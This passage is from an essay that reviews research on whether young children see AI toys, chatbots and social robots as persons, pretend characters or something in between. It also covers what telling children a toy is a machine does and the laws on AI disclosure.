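One child can see the same toy both as somebody and as a product, as Joon did with Grok. Which view is stronger may depend on the toy's features, the child, and what adults have said about the toy.

### Why people see minds in things

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that three factors make people anthropomorphise more, and each leads to a prediction about AI toys.

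One factor is how readily children draw on their knowledge of humans. Everyone knows far more about being a person than about being a rocket or a language model, so people use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things, especially when it comes to mind easily and seems to fit. Humanlike cues, such as saying "I" or having a birthday, bring it to mind very easily, so a toy with more of them should seem more like a person. A child who has another explanation ready, perhaps because she knows how chatbots work, should anthropomorphise the toy less.

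Another factor is the wish to predict things, which psychologists call effectance motivation. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by one of the theory's authors, describes this as a desire for control, predictability and understanding. If a child decides that Grok is in a bad mood, she can explain its silence and has some idea of what might help. So a toy that behaves erratically should seem more like a person than one that always works.

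The last factor is the wish for company. People who lack human connection may look for it elsewhere, so compared with a child who has plenty of friends, a lonely child should see Gabbo as more like a person.

The surprising prediction that erratic toys seem more human than ones that work well has some support. In 2010, Adam Waytz and colleagues reported that adults saw more of a mind in computers that often malfunctioned. The prediction would also explain why some children say that a silent chatbot is hungry or tired. But Nina decided that Grem simply didn't work, as people say of a broken machine. Perhaps a child puts a few odd replies down to the toy's mood, but decides that it has no moods if it fails constantly.

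### Thirty-five studies of chatbots

Jayathilake and Ma used the three factors to organise their review of children and LLM chatbots. They searched three databases for studies published between 2022 and August 2025 in which people under 18 interacted with an LLM chatbot. They read 178 papers in full and kept 35, rejecting the others mostly because the participants or the type of interaction didn't fit.

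Researchers in 19 studies said a humanlike persona, such as a backstory or an accent, had led children to treat the chatbot as human. Sixteen studies cited companionship, for example a chatbot that encouraged the child or introduced itself as a friend, and 14 cited help that adapted to the child, such as questions that became harder. Ten involved a non-human character, such as a penguin, an emu or a friendly tree.

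The review also groups what children did in response. A study could count in several rows.

| What children did | Studies (of 35) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formed a social tie with the chatbot | 20 | Treating it as a teammate, teacher or close friend |
| Explained its failures in human terms | 12 | Saying that it was "not listening" |
| Showed it respect, felt outdone by it or abused it | 12 | Thanking it for its time |
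| Tested the limits of the relationship | 10 | Asking its age, or telling it a secret |
| Saw it as both a program and a social being | 8 | Calling it human-made but able to think for itself |

These numbers are counts of papers, so we can't infer causes from them. Designers usually give children's chatbots a persona, so personas will come up often in the papers whether or not they have much effect. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the same chatbot with and without a persona.

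The review is also weak evidence of how a four-year-old sees a talking plush rocket. Most of the systems were not toys, and most of the studies were short. Participants were as old as 17, and the most commonly studied age was 12, which 21 studies included. Twenty-eight studies used OpenAI's models, so the results may partly reflect how those models talk.

I also have doubts about how some of the findings fit the theory. Jayathilake and Ma link adaptive help to the wish to predict, because it makes the chatbot more predictable. But Epley and colleagues argue that people see minds in things in order to reduce uncertainty, so a chatbot that is already predictable should give them less reason to see a mind in it. The children's explanations of breakdowns are a better match for the wish to predict.

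Jayathilake and Ma conclude from the ten studies with non-human characters that good conversation may be enough to make children anthropomorphise a character, whatever it looks like. If so, making a toy look like a machine would do little to prevent it. Their conclusion is plausible and would explain a good deal about Grok. But several of the characters had cartoon faces or voices, and some had movements that matched their speech, so the studies didn't test conversation alone. Children who have been read picture books are also already used to thinking of a talking tree as a kind of person.

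The review reports deliberate abuse of chatbots only among adolescents, based on one study. The children who called Curio's toys ugly and dumb were aged 6 to 11, so the abuse probably appears limited to adolescents because of the ages researchers happened to study.

### Voice and body

In 2020, Ying Xu and Mark Warschauer asked children aged 3 to 6 to describe a Google Assistant they had talked to. Most called it something like a device, a machine or a phone, but 17% called it a human or a girl. Others gave answers in between, such as "like a human but not a human". One child drew it as a girl in a dress and said the girl had no arms.

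Most of these children believed that the assistant could think and remember. When asked why, the children often mentioned that it could hold a conversation and that its replies depended on what they had said. So the relevance of the replies may matter at least as much as the sound of the voice. In a 2024 experiment by Xu and colleagues, some children talked to an agent that responded to what they said, and others to one that gave generic feedback. Both groups answered about equally often at first, but as the session went on, children became more engaged with the responsive agent. *Child–robot relationship formation* (2020), a review of 86 papers, also lists a robot's responsiveness among the features that predict how children relate to it.

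This evidence is about engagement and closeness, which a child can feel without thinking of the toy as a person. But it suggests that a toy with a charming voice and irrelevant answers, as Curio's toys often had, would lose much of its appeal.

Adults respond to voices too. Michelle Cohn and colleagues had adults and children aged 7 to 12 talk to Alexa, and roughly 30 to 40% of each group said it was like a real person. The proportion was slightly higher among children, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

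The evidence on whether having a body matters is less consistent. In a 2011 study by Tanya Beran and colleagues, children aged 5 to 16 who thought a robot was alive mostly cited its humanlike appearance and apparently spontaneous movement. But other children saw more of a mind in Alexa than in the Roomba, even though the Roomba moves around by itself. The two findings are compatible if children use whatever cues a machine offers. Beran's robot behaved rather repetitively, so it gave children few signs of intelligence to mention.

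The best way to separate the effects of these cues is to vary them in the same system. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ying Xu and others, in which speech and embodiment shaped children's perceptions of a generative AI partner. A plush toy combines the two, since the voice comes from inside the toy the child is hugging. On this evidence, I'd expect a moving toy such as Miko 3 to seem more alive than Grok if they conversed equally well, but a talkative Grok to seem more alive than a Miko 3 that kept mishearing.

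### Memory

We expect friends to remember us. In one of the chatbot studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children tested the chatbot's loyalty by checking whether it remembered details from earlier. The ToyTalk children ran similar tests on the toys they had designed. In another study from the review, children became frustrated when the chatbot repeated itself or couldn't recall what they had shared.

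These studies show that children care whether a talking character remembers them. They don't show whether memory makes the character seem more like a person, because none of them compared a chatbot that remembered with one that didn't. A toy company could test this by switching off memory in half of its toys.

A toy that remembers more might not always seem more like a person. A friend remembers the name of a child's dog but forgets what the child had for lunch, so a toy that repeated a child's exact words months later might seem more like a recording.

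Xiao and colleagues suggest letting children inspect what a toy has stored and negotiate what it should remember, to give them more control over its behaviour. This might also change what children think the toy is, because they can't directly inspect or edit a friend's memory.

### "I would feel very sad"

Miko 3 claimed to have feelings, but the best experiment on such claims did not find that they make a toy seem more like a person to children.

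van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2022), in *On sharing and caring*, had 293 children aged 7 to 10 talk with a NAO robot in a science museum. With some children the robot engaged in self-disclosure, which means sharing something personal that usually shows some vulnerability. With others it gave only facts about itself. It also asked some of the children in each group questions, and didn't ask the rest any.

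In an earlier study, high-school students felt closer to a robot that revealed worry, embarrassment and loneliness than to one that gave only facts, and they trusted it more. This gave the researchers a reason to expect that self-disclosure would bring children closer to the robot. But the younger children who heard the robot's disclosures were less inclined than the others to think that it could understand their feelings, and no more likely to see it as a potential friend.

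Perhaps hearing the robot confide in them reminded the children that it was a machine. Or the robot may have seemed less interested in the children's troubles when it talked about its own.

The robot's questions had a clearer benefit. Children who were asked questions trusted it more, apparently because they thought it was better at understanding what they were thinking. Curio's toys constantly ask children questions, starting with their names, and this may build trust more than declarations of affection do.

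The experiment doesn't show that a toy's emotional claims are harmless. Unlike a robot's account of its own difficulties, "I would feel very sad if you went away" is about the child and gives her some responsibility for how the toy feels. A four-year-old may also take such a sentence more literally than a nine-year-old.

### Culture, loneliness and experience

In 2014, Suleman Shahid, Emiel Krahmer and Marc Swerts compared how children in Pakistan and the Netherlands played with a robot and with a friend. The Pakistani children expected more of the robot socially and were more disappointed when it failed to understand them. Their expressions were also more animated while they played. This could be a cultural difference, or robots may have been more of a novelty in Pakistan. The chatbot research can't show which explanation is right, because 18 of the 35 studies in the review came from the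 United States and the reviewers included only papers in English.

The evidence on loneliness comes mostly from adults. In 2008, Epley and three colleagues found that lonelier people were more likely to see minds in gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner. For young children, the closest evidence comes from research on imaginary companions, which doesn't suggest that children invent them because they lack real friends. Studies of AI toys have not measured loneliness, so there is no good reason yet to assume that a child who loves Gabbo is lonely.

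Experience with a machine could make children see it as more or less like a person. Takayuki Kanda and colleagues put a robot in a Japanese elementary school for two months in the 2000s, and the children asked it fewer personal questions over time. Sunhyo Oh and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with children aged 8 to 10 and a generative AI system. The children began with questions such as "Do you go to school?" and moved towards asking for help or information.

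This could mean that the machine came to seem less like a person, but people also stop asking a friend when her birthday is once they know. Jayathilake and Ma cite research in which people who used text chatbots more often found them more humanlike, though this may be because people who find chatbots humanlike choose to use them more.

### Telling children that it's a machine

Parents can tell a child what a toy is, even if they can't do much about its voice. Early attempts to influence children's views of robots this way had little effect. In one, researchers explained a robot's technology to children and let them control it, but the children still felt companionship towards it. In another, children watched somebody program a robot and still thought it had feelings and free will. In a third, an adult introduced the robot either as a friend or as a machine, but this didn't affect whether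 children thought it could think or feel.

van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, thought they knew why. Children are quite capable of believing that people built a machine and that it has a mind. Explaining the motors and programs leaves that belief alone, so the researchers decided to talk about the mind.

In one study, 144 children aged 8 and 9 at Dutch primary schools each spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot, which an assistant secretly controlled. The robot made small talk, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times. For half the children, she explained that the robot lacked human capacities such as intelligence, emotion, self-awareness and an understanding of other people. After the story, for example, she said that somebody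 had put it into the robot's computer beforehand. The other children heard unrelated remarks of the same length, such as one about the dragons and wizards in fairy tales. The robot said the same things to every child.

The children then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the questions measured | Told what the robot lacked | Told unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 |
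| Whether it is humanlike (first scale) | 1.60 | 3.53 |
| Whether it is humanlike (second scale) | 2.22 | 3.53 |
| Whether it is similar to the child | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Whether being with it feels like being with somebody | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| Trust in it | 3.89 | 4.33 |
| Closeness to it | 3.75 | 3.89 |

The children who heard the explanations saw the robot as having much less of a mind, trusted it a little less and felt about as close to it. All of the differences were statistically significant except the one for closeness.

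Some of the largest effects may come from children repeating what an adult had just told them. The first scale for humanlikeness showed the biggest difference, but the researchers acknowledge that it closely matched the experimenter's explanations. When children placed the robot on a nine-point line from human to machine, the explanations moved it by only about one point, a real shift but a good deal smaller than the drop from 3.53 to 1.60. The children answered straight after the session, so the study can't show whether they would have thought the same a week later.

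### When the robot says it

The experimenter gave the explanations instead of the robot, partly because children were more likely to believe her. A robot explaining that it has no sense of self would also seem contradictory, because giving that explanation implies self-knowledge.

*Transparent robots* (2023) reports a study of 276 children aged 8 to 10, in which a robot told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children trusted the robot less and felt less close to it. The statistical analysis linked both effects to children seeing the robot as less human.

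Closeness may have fallen this time because it hurts children more to hear "I don't have feelings" from the robot they are playing with than to hear from an adult sitting next to them that the robot has none. A simpler explanation is that the second study had nearly twice as many children, so it could detect a smaller difference. Closeness was slightly lower in the first study as well.

In a third experiment, *The wizard and I* (2022), some of the 168 children, aged 7 to 10, could see that a person was operating the robot. They thought it was less autonomous and less humanlike than the other children did, but they felt just as close to it and trusted it as much. When the robot described itself, children saw it as less similar to them, but closeness and trust again did not change.

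If a child learns that a toy such as Grok is nothing like her, one drawback may be that she makes less effort to explain what she meant when it misunderstands her. Li and colleagues (2024) had 71 children aged 4 to 8 make up stories with either a person or a generative AI partner. When the AI misunderstood, children often went along with what it had said, whereas they more often corrected a person. Children who saw the AI as more like themselves made more effort to repair the conversation. This is only a correlation, however, and more talkative children might both feel similar to the AI and correct it more.

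The robots in van Straten's experiments followed scripts, so they never contradicted the explanations. An LLM toy might contradict them, for example by telling a child that it is a computer program and then, minutes later, that it would love to go swimming.

A newer study tested the effect of an LLM chatbot's style of talking, though with older children and no toy. Pilyoung Kim, who led the study of Fluffo, and two colleagues had 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 read two transcripts in which a chatbot responded to an everyday social problem. In one it talked like a friend, and in the other it made clear that it wasn't human. The children more often preferred the friendly version and rated it more humanlike, trustworthy and emotionally close, though they found both equally helpful. Those who preferred it also reported worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress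 and anxiety, than the others. This is roughly what the theory's third factor predicts, although reading a transcript is very different from living with a talking toy.

These experiments are of little help in understanding children under 7, who are Curio's main market. Van Straten and colleagues expected their explanations to work partly because, at about 8 or 9, children get better at telling what is real in the media.

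### How often should a toy remind a child?

The experimenter in the 2020 study interrupted more than once a minute. The earlier explanations that failed were mostly given only once, so repetition might explain the later success as much as talking about the mind does. A study could test this by giving a single explanation of what the robot lacks to some children and fourteen to others.

Nobody could play properly with a toy that interrupted that often. Even an occasional reminder can spoil a pretend game, as happened when Gabbo announced that it never got tired. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, object to repeated reminders from chatbots for a different reason. They argue that people who confide in a chatbot usually know it isn't human, and that reminding a lonely person of this could make them feel more alone. They are not writing about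 preschoolers, who may know less about what they are talking to. But Gabbo's notice to Charlotte about the guidelines illustrates how a badly timed reminder can sound.

A parent could choose a better moment, such as after the game, to say that Gabbo can't really feel sad. The 2020 experiment suggests that an adult's explanation needn't spoil the child's affection for the toy. Kim's team found some signs that a parent's presence changes how hard children work to understand an AI character, so just being there might help.

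### Rules on what a toy may say about itself

Well before there were AI toys, Margaret Boden and others proposed a set of ethical principles for robots, which Van Straten and colleagues cite. One principle is that robots shouldn't deceive vulnerable users and that "their machine nature should be transparent". Goodacre similarly wants small children's toys to make clear that they are computers without feelings.

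The Cambridge team's call to limit how far toys can affirm friendship is more specific. A regulator could enforce it fairly easily, because testers can ask a toy whether it is the child's best friend and record the answer. Its effect on children's views is less certain. In the museum experiment, a robot's personal disclosures didn't make children more likely to see it as a friend, and children may well love a toy that never mentions friendship. Even if children's feelings stayed the same, the limit would partly address the practitioner's objection to deceiving them.

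Jayathilake and Ma want chatbot design to vary with the child's age, since a chatbot that suits a 14-year-old might lead an 8-year-old to treat it as a parent. For toys, this would mean stricter rules for a plush rocket sold to three-year-olds than for a robot sold to ten-year-olds.

Laws already in force mainly address whether users know they are talking to a machine. Since November 2025, New York has required companies that run AI companions to tell users they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbots to tell users known to be minors that they are talking to AI, and to remind them at least every three hours. The EU's AI Act has imposed a similar duty since August 2026, except where it is obvious that the user is talking to AI. The American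 laws seem to have been written for apps, but they may well cover a toy that keeps up a relationship with a child. The coming moratoriums in both states go further and will stop the sale of some of these toys.

Children in the Cambridge study played with Gabbo for only minutes, so they would never have heard a three-hourly reminder. The reminder would also address the wrong question, because a four-year-old can see that a plush robot isn't human but may not know whether it can be sad or miss her. None of these three laws specifically requires a toy to tell her that.

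## Do children believe the toy is a social being, or are they pretending?

Researchers disagree about whether children more often believe that a toy has feelings or pretend that it does, and some think that neither "belief" nor "pretence" describes what children are doing. Telling a child that her toy has no feelings corrects a mistake if she believed it had them, but tells her nothing new if she was pretending.

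### Five explanations for a hungry bear

Rosa, an invented four-year-old, has a talking bear. One afternoon she says it's hungry and holds a wooden carrot to its mouth.

According to the oldest account, Piaget's, Rosa has made a mistake. He thought that young children see life and awareness nearly everywhere, then gradually restrict them to things that move, things that move by themselves, and finally living creatures. A bear that answers back seems to act on its own, so Rosa believes it is alive and therefore needs to eat.

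In 1996, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued instead that people respond socially to machines automatically, whatever they believe about them. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, describe one of the experiments behind this view. A computer taught adults facts in a male or female voice. Adults who heard the male voice later said the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard the female voice said the opposite. Presumably nobody thought the computer was a man or a woman. In the same way, the bear's voice could trigger habits Rosa has learned with people, even if she knows it has no stomach.

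Clark and Fischer argue that people treat a social robot as the depiction of a character, much as they treat a puppet. They distinguish the raw object (fabric, plastic and a battery), the object as a prop representing somebody, and the character it represents. People switch easily between these. When Rosa offers the carrot to the character, she can still know that the toy in her lap runs on a battery.

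Others suspect that talking robots fit neither of the familiar categories, living and non-living, and that children are forming a new one. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, compare asking which of the two a robot belongs to with asking whether an orange object is red or yellow, where the sensible answer is neither, or both. Rachel Severson and Stephanie Carlson made a similar proposal in 2010. On this account, Rosa may sincerely think that the bear gets hungry, but in a way particular to talking bears.

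Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, noticed that children with robotic pets often cared less about whether a robot was alive than about whether it was "alive enough" for some purpose. A child might consider a toy bear alive enough to feed but not alive enough to need a vet. In *Alone Together* (2011), Turkle describes taking her teenage daughter to see live giant tortoises at a museum. The tortoises barely moved, and her daughter thought robots would have done just as well.

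None of these writers discusses Rosa's bear, but their accounts suggest different answers to three practical questions.

| Account | Does the bear need real food? | What if it stops working? | What if an adult throws it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She mistakes it for something alive | Yes, or it will starve | It is ill or dead | The adult has hurt it |
| She responds socially without any belief | No | It is broken, and she stops talking to it | She has lost a toy, though she might flinch if it cried out from the bin |
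| She is playing with a depicted character | The character does, but the toy doesn't | The character is asleep, or the battery is flat, and she can say either | She misses the character but doesn't think anybody was hurt |
| She has a new category for it | No, but it has real needs of its own | It is hurt, and somebody should mend it | This is wrong, partly for the bear's sake |
| It is alive enough for a purpose | Not for this game | It is no longer alive enough to play with | This matters if she still wanted it for something |

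A child could cry about the bear being put in the bin on any of these accounts, so crying is very little help in choosing between them. The question about food is a better way to identify a child who thinks the bear is alive. Turkle's account is the hardest to test because almost any answer fits some purpose, but she was describing how children talk, not trying to predict what they would do.

If the bear is an AI toy, it might answer "Yum!" or tell Rosa that it doesn't eat. It may also have a real need that resembles hunger, as Gremmy did when its battery ran out. A child who says a toy with a low battery is hungry may be using the closest word she knows.

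### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues studied how 80 children understood AIBO, Sony's robot dog. AIBO could find and kick a ball and learned from how people treated it, but it couldn't hold a conversation. Half the children were about 3 or 4 years old (34 to 50 months), and half were about 5 or 6 (58 to 74 months). Each child played with both AIBO and a stuffed dog and answered questions about them. The full results were published in 2006.

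The children said much the same about the two dogs but behaved differently with them. They were more often wary of AIBO and more often tried to get a response from it. They more often mistreated the stuffed dog, and more often animated it themselves, for example by making it walk or bark. An early account of the research, the University of Washington's *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons* (2002), describes children tossing, squishing and sitting on stuffed animals, but stroking AIBO's back and petting it behind the ears.

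The children may have behaved differently with AIBO for reasons other than an unstated belief that it was more alive. A machine that walks towards a child is alarming whether or not the child thinks it's alive, and children don't need to move a toy dog that can walk by itself. They may also take more care with an unfamiliar metallic object than with a soft one.

The similar answers are hard to interpret too. If the children were pretending when they said the stuffed dog had feelings, they may also have been pretending about AIBO. Or they may have been pretending about one dog and serious about the other. Their interview answers don't show which.

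Batya Friedman, one of the researchers, thought that children have a rich fantasy life with stuffed animals, but that AIBO might confuse the boundary between real and imaginary because it gives social cues of its own. An AI toy is soft and can't move, like a stuffed dog, so a child has to make it walk, but like AIBO it can respond to her, in this case by replying when she speaks.

In 2009, Gail Melson and colleagues compared how children aged 7 to 15 responded to the robot dog AIBO and a living dog. Nearly half of the children petted AIBO gently at least once, according to The Psychologist, and they were no more likely to say it was okay to hit AIBO than to hit the real dog. Across all the moral questions, 76% gave AIBO some moral standing, meaning that it can be wronged, compared with 86% for the real dog.

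The 76% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of the five moral questions asked whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage, or to destroy it, if you no longer liked it. As Kahn and colleagues point out, a child could say no to both questions about an expensive computer, just because getting rid of it would be wasteful.

### Robovie goes into the closet

Kahn and colleagues designed the Robovie experiment partly to ask better moral questions. They recruited 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, all older than most of the children Curio sells to. Robovie was a humanoid robot about 120 cm tall, with wheels, two arms, and a head and eyes that moved. An operator secretly controlled it, so it could interact with the children much better than it could have by itself.

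Each child spent about 15 minutes with the robot, Robovie. It shook the child's hand, talked about an aquarium, and won an argument with the experimenter about where a piece of coral came from. It asked for help moving a ball that was in its way. It complimented the child's "orange" shoes, which weren't orange, then apologised and explained that it couldn't see colours well. The child and Robovie played a guessing game, and Robovie asked for a hug.

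During the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie it had to go into the closet because they didn't need it any more. Robovie said this wasn't fair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. "You're just a robot," she told it. "It doesn't matter to you." Robovie replied that it did matter and that she had hurt its feelings. As she led it away by the arm, it said it was scared of being alone in the dark, but she put it in the closet anyway.

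Until then, nearly all the children had been friendly to the robot, with 97% shaking its hand and 94% hugging it. When it was wrong about their shoes, 58% didn't correct it, and 37% of those children later said they had wanted to be polite or had found the situation awkward. One explained that they had only just met and he didn't want to embarrass it. But hardly any of the children spoke up about the closet. They may not have minded, or they may not have wanted to argue with an adult running an experiment.

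A 50-minute interview followed. These are the percentages of each age group who clearly agreed with some of the statements.

| Statement | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn in the game | 70% | 93% | 57% |
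| A person can't sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote for president | 53% | 27% | 20% |

Overall, 54% objected to putting Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and 0% for a broom.

The researchers then applied a stricter test of whether an objection was moral. A child also had to say that the act would be wrong even in a country where people did it to robots all the time, and to give a reason based on fairness or the robot's welfare. Only 31% of the children passed this test for Robovie. Even for a person, only 74% passed, so the test probably misses some children who have moral objections.

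The children's answers fit badly with the idea that they mistook Robovie for something alive. Only 14% called it a living being, while 48% said it wasn't one and 38% wouldn't choose. One child said, "He's like, he's half living, half not." The media equation can explain the handshakes and hugs, but it suggests that children would deny the robot's feelings once they had time to think, and most didn't. Kahn and colleagues think the refusals to choose point to a new category.

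The experiment gave children unusually good reasons to believe in Robovie's feelings. The robot told them that it was hurt and scared, and 81% rejected the suggestion that a person at a computer was controlling it. Every child saw the robot protest being put in the closet, so the study can't show how many would have objected if it had gone quietly. That comparison would be useful for AI toys because companies can decide whether a toy complains when a child puts it away.

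### Is Robovie like Kermit?

Clark and Fischer explain the same answers without a new category. Most of the children said that Robovie had feelings, yet only 11% clearly said that a person couldn't sell it. Holding both views about a human being would be alarming, but "Robovie" can mean either the machine or the character. A child may have the character in mind when asked about feelings and the machine when asked about selling. Similarly, "Kermit" means the character in "Kermit loves to sing" and the puppet in "Kermit is in a museum". A child could also reasonably describe a lifeless object that depicts somebody living as "half living, half not".

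Children get plenty of practice at this. By age 3 or 4, they alternate between giving stage directions, such as "Pretend I'm a witch", and speaking as the character. The account also explains why people have real emotions about things they know aren't real. When researchers showed 150 women students a funeral scene from the film *Steel Magnolias*, about 20% cried, though none of them thought the actress had really lost a daughter. So Rosa could sob over the bear in the bin without believing it was suffering.

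Clark and Fischer are cautious about young children, however. They cite research in which children didn't understand how television represents physical objects until about age 4, or distinguish fictional worlds as adults do until 7 or later. They call it "an open question" what children understand about social robots at each age. Many AI toys are made for children of these ages.

Clark had made a version of this argument in a 2008 lecture, and Kahn and colleagues responded to it. They pointed out that the children held to their views for about an hour, even when the interviewer challenged them, and that the children's behaviour matched what they said. This evidence isn't decisive, because children can keep up a pretend game all afternoon, and people who love a novel will defend their view of its hero for at least as long.

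Some evidence that children aren't pretending comes from Severson's 2010 dissertation on Pleo, a robot dinosaur. When children aged 7 and 10 said that something could feel, she asked whether they had to pretend that it could. Their answers showed that they were pretending about a stuffed dog, but they said they weren't pretending about Pleo.

This is a serious problem for the view that children are only playing along, though the words "have to" may matter. A stuffed dog does nothing when a child touches it, so she has to imagine its reaction, whereas a robot that responds to touch provides one. People watching a film don't feel that they have to pretend either. Severson's question may therefore have measured how much effort pretending took as well as whether children were pretending.

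### What the critics said

The journal published 29 replies to Clark and Fischer's article, several of them about children.

Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi argue that much of the evidence for the depiction account fits another view equally well. People buy and sell dogs, hold owners responsible for what their dogs do, and vary widely in how much they talk to them, yet nobody concludes from this that dogs are depictions. People may likewise see a robot as a real agent with a limited mind and limited moral importance. This would explain why children who thought Robovie had feelings were still content for somebody to sell it.

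Elizabeth Goldman, Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and Diane Poulin-Dubois point out that even infants follow a robot's gaze, while children come to understand gradually, during the preschool years, that robots are artefacts. If a baby responds socially to a robot before she knows what it is, her response can't depend on seeing it as a depiction. She might later learn to see it that way and still keep the earlier response.

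In *Social robots as social learning partners* (2023), Haber and Corriveau argue that children treat robots as sources of information and partners in learning, not as interactive toys. This is a weaker objection, because children also learn from characters on television. A child can believe what Grem says about dinosaurs and still think of Grem as a character.

Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch defend the new category with evidence about voice assistants. Children aged 6 to 10 said that a familiar assistant was intelligent, could be a friend and had some moral standing, but that it couldn't breathe and wasn't alive. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch also cite a 2020 study by Janik Festerling and Iram Siraj, in which children of the same ages had clear ideas about what people and objects are, and thought that assistants had features of both. These results are good evidence that children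 don't simply class assistants as people or as objects. The case against Clark and Fischer is weaker, because they could again reply that the child is thinking of the character when answering one question and of the device when answering another.

According to Jayathilake and Ma, Festerling and Siraj also argue that children's anthropomorphism is part of development, not a playful error or an "as-if" game, and that children's experience of what is distinctively human changes as they deal with machines that have only some human qualities. To pretend that a toy understands her, a child must first think that toys can't understand. Adults may assume they can't, but a child who has talked to Alexa since she was two may never have made that assumption.

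The objection is more convincing for some claims than for others. A child has good reason to say that her toy hears her and knows things, because it answers her questions. But she has never seen a machine get hungry for carrots, so pretence is a more natural explanation of Rosa's game.

Richard Gerrig questions whether people are pretending even when they respond to fiction. In a scene from Hitchcock's *Marnie*, a thief creeps past a cleaner with her shoes in her coat pockets. Gerrig describes a viewer who kept telling the thief that a shoe was about to fall out. He thinks the viewer was really giving her advice in the moment, but would have admitted straight afterwards that she couldn't hear him. Clark and Fischer (2023) largely accept this in *On depicting social agents*, their reply to critics, and Clark admits to yelling "Watch out!" at his own television. If adults can do this, Rosa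 might really worry about her bear for a moment and then truthfully say that it's only a toy.

Reeves similarly argued in his reply that your stomach lurches at an IMAX cinema when the camera goes over a mountain ridge, and you don't have to imagine anything first. Clark and Fischer agree that such reactions are fast and involuntary, and say they help to make a depicted scene absorbing. But they reject the claim that all social responses are automatic, because people vary too much. Almost every child shook hands with Robovie, compared with 78% of people in a Danish concert hall who returned the greeting of a robot that served drinks, and only 40% who returned the greeting of a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory.

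Clark and Fischer's answer to Eng, Chi and Gray, who wrote that people see robots as real social agents, is less convincing. They argue that something only "seen as" a real agent can't be one, so their critics have conceded that the robot is a depiction. That may be right about the robot, but the disagreement is about what the person believes. Someone who bites into a wax apple has mistaken a depiction for the real thing, and a three-year-old might make the same mistake with a talking bear.

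Clark and Fischer also predict that when a robot fails, people stop engaging with the character and notice the physical object behind it, as an audience does when the scenery falls over. Nina reacted like this when Grem ignored her. But the children who called a silent chatbot hungry or tired made the failure part of the story.

### Why it is hard to ask a child

An obvious way to find out what Rosa thinks is to ask her. Her answers could mislead for several reasons.

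In 2003, V. Heather Fritzley and Kang Lee reported that two-year-olds showed a consistent bias towards yes when adults asked them yes-or-no questions about objects. Four- and five-year-olds mostly showed no bias when they understood the question, but leaned towards no when they didn't. So a two-year-old's yes to "does the bear have feelings?", or an older child's no, could reflect these biases rather than what the child believes about the bear.

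A bias towards yes could produce the pattern that Clark and Fischer set out to explain, because a child who agreed with everything would say both that Robovie has feelings and that a person can sell it. This probably didn't happen, since the children were at least 9, and most didn't say yes to giving Robovie the vote or calling it a living being. But anyone who puts the same questions to four-year-olds should include some to which the sensible answer is no.

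An interviewer can also join the game by accident. If Rosa is feeding the bear and an adult asks "is he very hungry?", the adult has called the bear "he" and asked about the character in its presence. A child who is playing along will say yes. The Robovie children were in a similar position, because the experimenter who interviewed them had just lost an argument about coral to the robot. They had seen her treat it as someone whose opinion counted, and it would have been slightly rude to tell her that it had no mind.

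Words like "alive" and "real" are also ambiguous. "Alive" can mean that something grows and breathes, or just that it is active, and adults say that a phone has died without meaning that it was ever a living thing. Grok is a real toy but not a real rocket. Clark and Fischer think that many studies of adults also use ambiguous wording. In one, people rated how far gadgets, including a pillow that could give a hug, had "a mind of its own" or "free will". Clark and Fischer are sure that these people would have said no if asked whether the pillow *literally* had free will.

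Adding "really" to a question for a child may help, but it can also make the child think the answer should be no. Severson's question is better because it presents pretending as an acceptable answer. A bias towards answering yes can't easily explain her results, because it would have made children say they were pretending about Pleo too.

Researchers could also rely less on what children say. They could tell Rosa that the game is over, wait until the bear is out of the room, and ask her to fetch whatever the bear needs. A child who brings the charger has a different idea of the bear from one who brings a banana, though some children would bring a banana as a joke.

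### Can young children tell AI from people?

Common Sense Media claims that children aged 5 and under "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people". This could mean that a child mistakes the toy in front of her for a person, that she can't tell from a voice alone whether a person or a machine is speaking, or that she thinks an AI has feelings and cares about her as a person would.

Most of the evidence suggests that children don't mistake these toys for human beings. Few of the children aged 3 to 6 who talked to Google Assistant called it a human, although it had a human voice and no body to show that it wasn't one. The five-year-olds who watched NAO on a video call knew that it was a machine. In a 2007 study by Jennifer Jipson and Susan Gelman, cited by Kahn and colleagues, four- and five-year-olds rarely attributed biological properties to a robot dog, although they said it could perceive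 and think.

In a 2019 study of children aged 3 to 5, which Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois cite, the younger children were more likely than the older ones to say that NAO, a humanoid robot, was alive. But a child may think a robot is alive without thinking it's a person, just as she does with a cat.

None of these studies tests whether children can recognise an AI by voice alone, as they might have to on the phone. Synthetic voices can now fool many adults, so difficulty with this would hardly be unique to children under six. Voice recognition also has little to do with toys, because a child holding a toy can see that it isn't a person.

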